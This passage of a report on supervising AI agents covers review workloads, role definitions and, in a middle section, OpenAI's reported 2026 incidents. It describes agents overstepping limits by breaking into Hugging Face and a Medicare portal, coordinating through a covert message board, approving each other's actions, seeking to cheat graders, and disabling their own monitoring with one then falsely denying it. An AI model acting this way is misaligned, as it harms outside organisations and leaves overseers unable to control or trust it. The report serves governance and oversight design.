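If each of the ten agents stops until it gets an answer, no more than ten requests can be waiting, but the agents spend much of their time idle. The supervisor can answer 60 requests an hour, so each agent gets six answers an hour instead of 12, and the company gets roughly half the work it expected.

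Five agents would produce a load of 1, meaning their requests would take up all of the supervisor's time. That is still too high because requests arrive unevenly. She can't recover the time she spends idle in quiet periods, so she would never clear the backlog from busy ones. One person can therefore supervise fewer than five agents. With four agents, the load is 0.8, and if requests arrive at random, the average wait is about two minutes. At a load of 0.95, the average wait is nearly ten minutes.

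The backlog may never appear, because the supervisor can clear it by reading faster, so an empty queue is poor evidence that the supervisor is coping. Participants in Yan's experiment who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. At that speed, ten agents would produce a load of only 0.27, but these participants approved 40% of the overreach.

The same problem affects code review. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. If each agent delivers two pieces of code an hour, a supervisor who spends 10.8 minutes on each piece can cover two agents. At 5.8 minutes, she seems able to cover five. These times include working with the agent as well as checking its code, so they are only a rough guide.

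### Ways to reduce the load

The table shows four ways to reduce the load from ten agents. The figure for standing rules is calculated from the reduction in requests that Yan measured, and the other figures are invented examples.

| Change | Requests per agent per hour | Minutes per review | Load | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 1 | 2.0 | Nothing, but one person cannot keep up |
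| Standing rules | 7.3 | 1 | 1.2 | Judgement of each case that a rule settles |
| Batching | 2 batches of 6 | 2 per batch | 0.67 | Speed, and separate attention to each request |
| Narrower authority | 5 | 1 | 0.83 | Some of the work the agent could do |
| Automatic checks | 1.2 | 1 | 0.2 | Human review of most actions |

Batching requests saves time only when they are related. A supervisor might review six edits to one feature in two minutes, but six unrelated commands would still take her six minutes, so the load would stay at 2. She may also overlook one bad request among five good ones.

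Narrower authority removes requests altogether, but when a task needs the missing access, a person has to do that part.

Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money. They received 10.9 requests on average instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who decided on every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. It is unclear why they approved more, because the experiment compared whole designs rather than isolating one feature.

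Automatic checks reduce supervisors' load most. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model judges the riskier actions. It does not see the agent's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision. Anthropic reports that the model blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged later, so they leave out anything nobody noticed. Anthropic says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high.

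Sending the doubtful cases to a person does not fully solve this. In a third group in Yan's experiment, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to people. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but people still approved them 46% of the time. Organisations should therefore remove the access an agent would need for actions it should never take, instead of adding another approval request.

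### What the supervisor's role should specify

The supervisor's role definition should state the number of agents and the hours set aside for reviewing them. To set these, the employer can count requests in the logs and time some careful reviews, then aim for requests to fill well under 100% of the reviewing time, such as 70%. If each agent makes 12 requests an hour and each request takes a minute to review, a full-time supervisor could cover three agents, and someone who reviews for half the day could cover one. The employer should repeat the calculation whenever the agents become faster or get new tasks.

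The role description should also specify what the supervisor sees before deciding. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secret files without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but seeing clearly what will change gives any supervisor something concrete to check.

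The supervisor also needs to see the agent's earlier actions, because permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. An agent might be allowed to read customer records and to send email, but not to email those records to an outsider. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents a screen that links each request to the agent's history and shows their combined effect.

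Supervisors should not decide alone how much freedom an agent gets, although some tools, including Tencent's, let users loosen the default limits. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the autonomy they gave agents, while the type of work explained only 2%. Two developers might therefore apply very different controls to the same risky job unless the organisation sets minimum controls.

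Training should cover the underlying work as well as the agent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects and beginners resolved 17%, although the groups were small, with seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The EU AI Act will also require overseers of high-risk systems to be competent.

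Practice with planted defects may help too. Participants resolved 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their results. Because every participant received this feedback, the improvement could be due to either the feedback or the practice.

Finally, someone else should regularly check the supervisor's decisions, including a sample of the requests she approved. This requires a record, but only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agents' actions.

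The checks should be frequent and hard to predict. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The extra care people take after a failure may not last long, though this evidence is weak because the second figure comes from six people.

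## OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026

The developers in those studies could at least see an agent's next action and refuse it. In June and July 2026, agents at OpenAI got into other organisations' computers while nobody was approving their actions, and the company found out only afterwards. In October it disclosed two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

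Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. An experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of what followed. According to its technical report, OpenAI ran the tests without some of the safeguards that customers' models have, to measure the tested models' full abilities.

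Formally, the agents had little authority. Each could use an isolated computer without internet access and install software from an internal store. Its instructions allowed it to attack one target program through one specified weakness, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. But the store could reach the internet, and until 5 July many agents shared one login to it. The agents used the store to exchange messages and get online, then broke into Hugging Face with login details they found on the web. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

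The technical report and a shorter article, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give this sequence:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
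| 4–5 July | The store crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took it offline, cancelled the agents' logins and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | The rebuilt store was back in use | Restarted the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing, because it did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
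| 19–21 July | Another alert led staff to the agents | Stopped the tests, told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July |

The responders on 27 June traced the alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other machines. But eight days later, the leaders dealing with the crashed store did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Apparently no rule required anyone to pass this information to whoever decided about the restart.

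It is also unclear who could have stopped the run. The on-call staff "advised", which may mean the decision was someone else's. OpenAI gives the date of the restart but does not identify, by name or role, the person who approved it, or say what that person had to see before approving it.

Hugging Face learned of OpenAI's part in the attack nine days after the break-in began, but only one day after the alert that exposed the agents. By then, the company had found the intrusion and locked the agents out.

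### Approval from other agents

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) provides the best evidence about the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

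Most of the agents were looking for information about how OpenAI scored the test so they could cheat. They already had a way to produce the right answers, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have raised their scores.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was out of scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person. None of them did, and some saw no easy way to do it.

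The agents also developed something that looked like governance. They named owners for pieces of work, put actions on hold and gave each other vetoes. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, got no reply and went ahead. In another, an agent asked whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed it, and the first complied.

None of these approvals carried any authority. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its instructions did not cover an attack on Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on. A company whose agents can message each other, as BNY's can, has the same weakness if an agent will accept approval from any sender. Software should accept approvals only from people authorised to give them.

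The investigators also could not explain why the attack lost momentum. Early on 12 July many agents, including those coordinating the attack, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. OpenAI did not yet know about the attack, so a supervisor probably did not intervene to stop it.

### What the investigation left out

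OpenAI set the dates for this investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six closely match questions that METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that the agents deceived them.

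The larger gap for governance is the review's scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only. The investigators give 26 June as the official start, but nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes.

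The investigation therefore provides strong evidence about the agents but almost none about the people, since it does not test OpenAI's account of the warning in May, the advice on 27 June or the restart. Assurance in the sense of the EU Code would cover those decisions. According to OpenAI's first statement (OpenAI, 2026), the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the company's own review, but that review is still OpenAI's account of its own conduct.

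### What OpenAI changed after July

OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model on 25 July. It also tightened the isolation of its test computers and restricted their internet access. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

The changes to supervision matter more for other organisations. OpenAI already had software that read models' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, but had not used it on these tests. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests its more capable models with tools. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be right, but the company made it after the break-in, when it knew what to look for.

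An alert also has to lead to a decision. On 27 June the alert worked and responders found its cause, but the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The responders on 27 June could not have established that, so the rule would have required a pause if OpenAI had classed the alert at that level. In August the company was still working out its severity levels.

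The timing looks adequate for an attack like this one. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause should come within about an hour. The agents took almost 13 hours to get from running commands on one Hugging Face server to administrator access across several groups of machines. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert, such as when the supervisor is asleep.

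After the break-in, OpenAI also promised clearer rules on who must respond, who can stop a run, who approves a restart and who tells the affected organisations. Role definitions ordinarily include these responsibilities.

### The Medicare data portal

The breach in Australia happened about three weeks before the one at Hugging Face, but came to light later. OpenAI had asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI intended the model to use published statistics. Instead, the model got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It ran commands there, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own.

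The portal holds combined figures rather than patients' histories, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying that the agent had met blocks and "didn’t accept no for an answer". The agent had permission to use published figures, but its access also let it try to get others.

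Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from documents tabled in parliament. The agent entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after the Hugging Face break-in led it to search billions of old runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, and the government told the public on 24 September.

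The announcement came 97 days after the breach. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before emailing the agency, and made the announcement 14 days after that. Monitoring could have shortened the first period. During the second, OpenAI either decided to wait or made no decision about telling the agency. It said it had spent that time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

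The notice was inaccurate as well as late. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. But OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which IT-Online reproduces at length, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. It is unclear when OpenAI learned this. Services Australia needed to know at once so that it could change the credentials.

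The Australian side was slow too. OpenAI had written to an address where members of the public report security problems, and Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of it nine days after it was sent. Services Australia had not itself detected the intrusion, and Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why.

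OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day of the decisive alert but took about a month to tell Services Australia. One likely reason is that Hugging Face had already announced an attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas nobody in the Australian government knew of a breach. If that is right, the victims who most need a warning, because they haven't noticed the breach, wait the longest for it.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company would now notify affected parties immediately. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes him as saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". He also said that OpenAI was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches. An Australian task force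 is considering whether the intrusion broke the law.

### Routine instructions taken as permission

The published summary of the two cases that OpenAI disclosed on 20 October includes no outside victim, but both cases directly concern how agents interpret delegated authority. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

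People rely on implied permission all the time. If the shop's head of customer service tells an employee to clear the refund backlog by Friday, the employee will assume that he may work late and ask a colleague for help, but not that he may switch off the fraud alerts, even if they slow him down. Nobody needs to tell him this, because he knows what the alerts are for and what would happen to him if he switched them off. An agent given the same instruction may treat the alerts as an obstacle to clearing the backlog.

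OpenAI suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning roughly that the agents tried too hard to complete their tasks and were not aiming to escape control. It also admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

The July tests give the idea some support. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join in. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to be persistent, and some of its training had rewarded agents for getting round broken tasks by forbidden means.

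Persistence explains the false denial less well. Lying about the monitoring does not obviously help an agent finish a task, unless it expected an honest answer to end its work. An organisation can't wait for the motive to be settled, and the motive matters little for its controls. An agent can weaken monitoring only if it has access to it, so the alerts and logs need to be kept where the agent cannot change them.

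### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

In August, before the suit, OpenAI had said that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have led to an earlier response. But it also described a rare and unexpected combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The agents had used previously unknown weaknesses in the store's software, and OpenAI had tested the isolated computers beforehand.

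Whether the attack was foreseeable depends on whether OpenAI had to foresee the particular weaknesses or only the general danger. It could hardly have predicted the weaknesses, but the danger was much easier to see by 7 July, when staff had already observed forbidden internet access, a message board and an administrator-level takeover of the store. OpenAI's later investigation also found that agents had used strangers' Hugging Face logins in May. The company does not say whether anyone knew this at the time, which could matter a great deal to California's case.

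### Unclear roles or ignored limits

Poorly defined roles explain much of what people at OpenAI did. The team that saw the message board in May, the on-call staff in June and the leaders in July each knew part of what was happening. The company's promise to clarify who can stop a run, approve a restart and notify victims suggests that those duties had been unclear. Clearer roles would probably have helped, and defining them takes few resources compared with halting a training run.

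They explain much less of what the agents did. The ExploitGym instructions named the permitted weakness and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents understood the limit, wrote that they were crossing it and carried on. The agents' role did lack an obvious way to report an impossible task and stop. OpenAI now trains its models to report such tasks and stop, but adding instructions is unlikely to make an agent safe if it already ignores clear ones.

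Written limits can still help. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack its systems during these tests when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses. The experiments do not show how much of the reduction came from the instructions and how much from the software.

A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when many agents are running. If 700 agents joined the attack, such a reduction would still have left about seven. Even one could have mattered, since a single agent found the Hugging Face logins and shared them with the rest. A limit that almost every agent follows may be enough for a shop with one refund agent, but it is weak protection for a company that runs tens of thousands at once.

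Technical limits can fail as well. OpenAI had blocked its agents from the internet, but they got online through a service that it had connected for convenience. An ordinary company should therefore check what an agent can reach through the systems it may use, as well as what the agent's own login allows. It should also assume that some barrier will fail while the agent seems to be working normally. A tool detected such a failure on 27 June, but nobody had a clear duty to stop the run.

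## Writing the two role definitions before an agent receives authority

OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to settle such questions before deployment. They should know who owns an agent, who approves its access, who monitors it, who reviews incidents and who can stop it, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports. In the guidance as it appears in New Business, the NCSC wants this settled before an agent is connected to real systems or data, and asks that the people responsible be "empowered and incentivised to intervene".

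An organisation can record most of the answers in two role definitions, one for the agent and one for its human supervisor. This section uses the shop's refund agent as an example, with invented figures. On an ordinary day the agent pays about 60 refunds of up to $100, averaging $30, and prepares about 60 larger ones for approval. It also refuses about 600 claims a week.

### Five levels of allowed autonomy

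The shop first has to decide how far the agent may act alone. Zheng and colleagues, whose ExxonMobil framework separates what an agent can do from what it may do, define five levels of allowed autonomy:

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | One bounded task, when a person calls it | Run each task | Looks up a courier record on request |
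| A2, "instructions on" | Recommend, but take no action | Decide and act | Recommends a refund, which an employee pays |
| A3, "eyes on" | Carry out a workflow, if each action has approval, is reversible or comes with some other protection | Supervise | Pays small refunds within a daily limit and waits for approval of larger ones |
| A4, "mind on" | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, even through irreversible actions | Set goals and handle exceptions | Clears the backlog of claims in whatever way its constraints allow |
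| A5, "mind off" | Make and carry out decisions under standing policies | Set policies | Runs the whole refund operation |

The refund agent can plan and use tools to complete a task that people have defined. This places it at the third level of the framework's separate capability scale, so A3 is the most autonomy it may have. The shop may still have reason to allow less. ExxonMobil keeps an assistant for oil field engineers at A2, although it could do more, because nobody can independently verify its conclusions and a mistake in sizing equipment cannot be undone once the equipment is down the well. A system that repairs gaps in drilling data works at A3, partly because people can check and reverse its repairs.

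The refund agent falls between these two. An employee can compare a refund with the courier's record, but a card payment is hard to take back. Letting the agent issue small refunds without approval therefore fits A3 only if the shop can enforce firm limits on the amounts. Otherwise, the agent belongs at A2.

The Australian Signals Directorate is stricter and recommends agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A cautious shop could conclude that this rules out letting an agent pay customers at all. A $100 ceiling arguably makes the task low-risk, which it clearly isn't without a ceiling.

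A level is too coarse to replace a role definition. A3 covers both an agent that waits for approval of every refund and one that pays 60 refunds a day without approval. Subbarayalu's *Designing Decision Rights for Agentic AI* proposes attaching authority to each action instead of to the agent. An agent might then read orders freely, need approval for payments and be unable to delete anything.

### The agent's role definition

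*Governing Delegated Authority in Agentic AI* (Buiting, 2026), a master's thesis based on a case study at the IT company CGI, similarly sorts actions into permitted, escalation-required and prohibited. It adds a versioned record of every decision about an agent's authority and a list of changes that trigger a new review. Buiting evaluated the design before any organisation had used it, partly through a questionnaire answered by six CGI practitioners, so the thesis gives reasons to expect the design to work but no results from its use.

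| Item | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Decide claims that a parcel never arrived, and pay the valid ones |
| Accountable owner | The head of customer service, by name |
| Permitted actions | Look up orders and courier records, pay or refuse claims within the limits below, and send messages from approved templates |
| Forbidden actions | Change bank details, pay any card except the original one, refuse a vulnerable customer, make promises outside the templates, run its own code, create other agents, or change its logs, alerts or limits |
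| Data access | Orders, courier records and earlier claims of the customer whose claim is open |
| Money limits without approval | $100 per claim, $100 per customer in 30 days, and $2,500 a day in total |
| Approval checkpoints | The team leader approves refunds above either $100 limit, up to $500. The finance director approves larger ones |
| Escalation | Conflicting evidence goes to the team leader and suspected fraud to the legal department. The claim waits |
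| Logging | Every record the agent opens, every action it takes or attempts, and every approver's name, in a store the agent cannot alter |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, when the login stops working unless the finance director renews it |
| Suspension | The agent stops paying and refusing if payments reach the daily limit, logging fails or no supervisor is on duty. Four wrong refusals in the weekly sample of 120 suspend its power to refuse. A new model returns it to its first stage |

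The daily limit comes from the executives' figure of $20,000 a week. If every small refund were wrong, the agent could lose at most $17,500 in seven days, which leaves $2,500 for larger refunds that people approve by mistake. The $2,500 is only an allowance, since nothing stops a tired approver from exceeding it. Small refunds total $1,800 on an ordinary day, so the daily limit should rarely delay honest customers.

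The NCSC calls an agent's forbidden actions "red lines". In August 2026 it advised organisations to document them before deployment, along with what is inside and outside the agent's scope, DIGIT reports. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

Promises are easy to overlook because sending a message seems harmless compared with sending money. Subbarayalu describes an insurer's agent that confirmed in writing that a customer had a protection their policy did not include. The agent had access to the product information, but nobody had decided what it could confirm to customers, and the mistake went unnoticed for three weeks. The article doesn't name the insurer, so outsiders can't check the story, but the refund agent could easily make the same kind of mistake by telling a customer that the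 shop will also pay for a replacement.

### Limits that depend on earlier actions

Most rows in the table cover a single action, but a series of permitted actions can produce a forbidden result, as it can with coding agents. If the refund agent reads one customer's record and then emails the contents to another customer, it has leaked personal data, even though its login permitted both steps. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but the agent needs both to do its job.

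*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* defines a policy that can deal with such cases. A policy *j* is a deterministic function

π*ⱼ*(*A*, *Pᵢ*, *s*\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

whose value is the probability that the agent's next action would violate the policy. The four inputs are:

- *A*, the agent's identity and registered details
- *Pᵢ*, the steps the agent has taken so far in this task
- *s*\*, the action it proposes to take next
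- Σ, facts that the organisation records across all its agents

"Deterministic" means that the same inputs always give the same answer, so an auditor can later reproduce any decision. Software outside the agent evaluates the function before each action, then allows the action, pauses it (for instance, to ask a person) or blocks it.

For the refund agent, the email policy could equal 1 if *s*\* is an email and either the address differs from the one on the open order or *Pᵢ* includes another customer's record, and 0 otherwise. Ordinary access control depends only on *A* and the type of action, so it can forbid all email but cannot forbid email after a particular lookup. An instruction such as "never share customer data" isn't a policy in this sense, because it makes a violation less likely but doesn't prevent it.

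Σ is necessary because some customers split a large claim into small ones. Suppose a customer makes four claims of $85 for one $340 order. Each claim is a separate task, and different copies of the agent may handle them, so *Pᵢ* never contains the earlier payments. The payment system can hold the second claim, which would bring the total to $170, only if there is a shared record of refunds per customer.

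An organisation with many policies combines their scores into the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

*v* = 1 − ∏(1 − π*ⱼ*)

Five policies that each score an action at 0.1 produce a combined score of about 0.41, so the software might block an action even though each policy gave it a low score. The paper recommends running new policies in a mode that only records what they would have done and comparing the results with real cases. The shop can avoid most of the problem by writing rules that return 0 or 1.

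The approach is still largely untested. The paper reports no experiments, and two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that builds such software. Kyvvu's scores indicate how serious a concern is, but they are not yet measured probabilities. An agent that can write and run code might bypass the check, so the refund agent is not allowed to write or run code. If the checking software fails, the shop must either block every payment or let them all through unchecked. When an agent handles money, the shop should block them.

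### The supervisor's role definition

| Item | Supervisor of the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Catch wrong payments and refusals, and stop the agent when they form a pattern |
| Powers | Approve or reject refunds up to $500, overturn a refusal, start the recovery of a wrong payment, and stop the agent without asking anyone |
| Limits | May not raise a limit, change the agent's instructions or restart it after a suspension |
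| Required competence | A year of handling claims by hand, and at least 16 of 20 planted errors caught in a test every six months |
| Evidence shown | The customer's message, the order, the courier's record, that customer's refunds in the past 30 days and the agent's steps, all taken from the original systems |
| Number of agents | One |
| Hours and deputy | 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. every day, on a rota of team leaders with a named deputy for each shift. Four and a half hours a day are free for reviews |
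| Duty to report | Tell the owner and the risk department the same day about any pattern of errors, or any pressure to approve faster |
| Reporting line for this role | The head of risk, who gains nothing from the agent's savings |

Reviewing sixty larger refunds at three minutes each takes three hours. By the load calculation used for coding agents, that fills two-thirds of a four-and-a-half-hour review allowance and leaves the rest for busy days and for reading refusals. If the shop cannot spare that much time, it should lower the number of claims the agent handles.

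The team leader's reporting line matters because stopping the agent on the last day of the quarter may make her own manager, the head of customer service, miss a savings target. If only that manager appraises her, she has good reasons not to use her power to intervene. The head of risk should therefore judge how she supervises the agent and have a say in her appraisal. She may still report to her manager for everything else.

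The company should also log how long each review takes, as IMDA suggests. Subbarayalu gives the example of a team whose average review falls from four minutes to 22 seconds in six months, without anyone breaking a rule. A fall that sharp is a good reason to recheck a sample of approvals.

### Four jobs and how few people can hold them

Running the refund agent involves four jobs: owner, supervisor, technical maintainer and independent checker. The owner also has to find the money for supervision. The maintainer builds the limits, installs updates and keeps the logs working. The checker, who works in the shop's risk department, tests the agent, samples the decisions of both agent and supervisor, and reports to someone other than the owner.

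A florist with three employees cannot fill four posts. The proprietor can be both owner and supervisor, since she bears the losses and so has good reason to look carefully. An outside IT contractor can maintain the agent. The checker has to be someone else, because people are bad at finding mistakes they have already approved. The florist's bookkeeper could compare 20 refunds a month with the orders, which takes about an hour.

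The same person should not be both maintainer and approver. Someone who can change the $100 limit and also release payments could pay himself, or could raise the limit one busy evening and forget to lower it. If a firm is so small that one person must do both, it should ask its bank or card processor to enforce a daily limit that this person cannot change alone.

### What to obtain from suppliers

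The shop built its refund agent using a language model and a platform that it bought. It bought the agent that reads complaint records as a complete product. The answers it needs about these products are often not public. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, and none about third-party testing for 23 of the agents.

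Four agents had no documented way for users to stop them. On some business platforms, the only choice was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A supervisor with only that choice has to shut down order tracking to stop bad refunds, and will probably hesitate. The researchers did not test the products, so some features may exist without being documented, and suppliers may have improved since. Only 4 of the 30 sent substantive comments when asked for corrections, which suggests that a small customer may also find it hard to get answers.

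HubSpot's Breeze, which lets companies assemble agents from templates, is one of the four without a documented way to stop an agent. It requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. A security firm tested the product, but HubSpot has not published the method or the results. Customers are responsible for each agent's safeguards, so a buyer who assumes the product includes them may have none.

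The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), offers a way to divide such duties. It splits an AI system into five layers: business use, information, application, platform and model. Each component should have exactly one accountable party. The application's developer builds the mechanism for stopping an agent, while the organisation that uses the agent is accountable for the related rules and training.

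For highly autonomous agents, CoSAI departs from its own principle and has the agent's provider and the application's developer share accountability. A buyer's contract should assign each duty to one of them. It also has to set the consequences if a supplier fails, because the framework sets none.

| Supplier | Minimum evidence under CoSAI | What the shop should also obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Description of the model and its training data, results of bias and attack tests, list of software components | Notice before any change of model, and time on the old version to repeat the tests |
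| Platform | Audit report on security controls, summary of a penetration test, promised response times for incidents | A way to check each action before it happens. Logs alone reveal a bad payment only afterwards |
| Complete agent | Documentation of its behaviour and of how people override it, audit report on security controls | Independent test results, and a demonstration that the shop can stop this agent without stopping others |

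The SOC 2 Type II audit report covers whether a supplier's controls worked over a period. It is useful evidence about data security, but almost none about whether the agent reads complaints correctly. If a supplier will not provide the rest, the shop can still buy the product but give it less authority. For example, it can let the agent read only a copy of the records, through a login the shop itself can cancel.

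Customers will rarely care which layer failed. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated its policy on bereavement fares.

### The order of work

| Step | Who signs | What blocks the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Approve the use | The executive responsible for customer operations | The purpose is vague, or ordinary software or a simpler process would do |
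| 2. Assess the risk | The head of risk | The worst plausible week costs more than $20,000, or no allowed level is acceptable |
| 3. Name the people | Each person, accepting the job | Any of the four jobs, or a deputy's place, is empty |
| 4. Write the two roles | The owner and the supervisor, with the risk department's consent | An action has no limit, or an approval has no approver |
| 5. Build the limits | The technical maintainer | A limit exists only in the agent's instructions |
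| 6. Test the agent and the stop procedure | The independent checker | A forbidden action succeeds, or a stop leaves payments running |
| 7. Issue credentials | The finance director | A signature is missing, or the login has no expiry date |
| 8. Widen authority | The finance director and the head of risk | The evidence falls short of the standard set in step 4 |

The finance director signs step 7 because she controls the payment system and did not build the agent. Until she signs, the agent uses a test login and works on copies of old claims, so the shop loses only time if there is a delay. The maintainer should not be able to create a live login without her signature.

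In step 5, the payment system has to check the limits at every payment. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical support agent that keeps relying on the permissions it had at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling tool, uses those old permissions, and then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking the limits at every payment would make the stolen access much less useful, though it would not keep the attacker out of the scheduling tool.

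For step 6, the checker tries to make the agent do everything on the forbidden list, including by hiding instructions in a customer's complaint. Then a team leader presses stop while 50 test refunds are under way. The checker records how long the payments take to stop, whether any customer received a message about a refund that was never sent, and whether every copy of the agent stopped. The NCSC also recommends an emergency shutdown, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. CoSAI suggests repeating these tests quarterly for supervised agents, and monthly or after every deployment for highly autonomous ones.

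Authority then grows in three stages. In the first, level A2, the agent has a read-only login and employees pay the refunds it recommends. After at least four weeks, the checker rechecks 300 random recommendations. If the checker finds no wrong payments, the agent may pay refunds that a person has approved. By the 3/*n* rule from Utah's pilot, that result means the true error rate is probably below 1%. If the checker finds an error, the maintainer fixes the cause and the checker draws a new sample from later cases.

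After a second clean sample, the agent may pay refunds of up to $100 on its own. At 420 small refunds a week, a 1% error rate would mean about four wrong payments and a weekly loss of about $126, which the shop can easily absorb. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports that Australia's cyber security agency likewise advises increasing autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature, though the agency leaves the numbers to each organisation.

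### Three events

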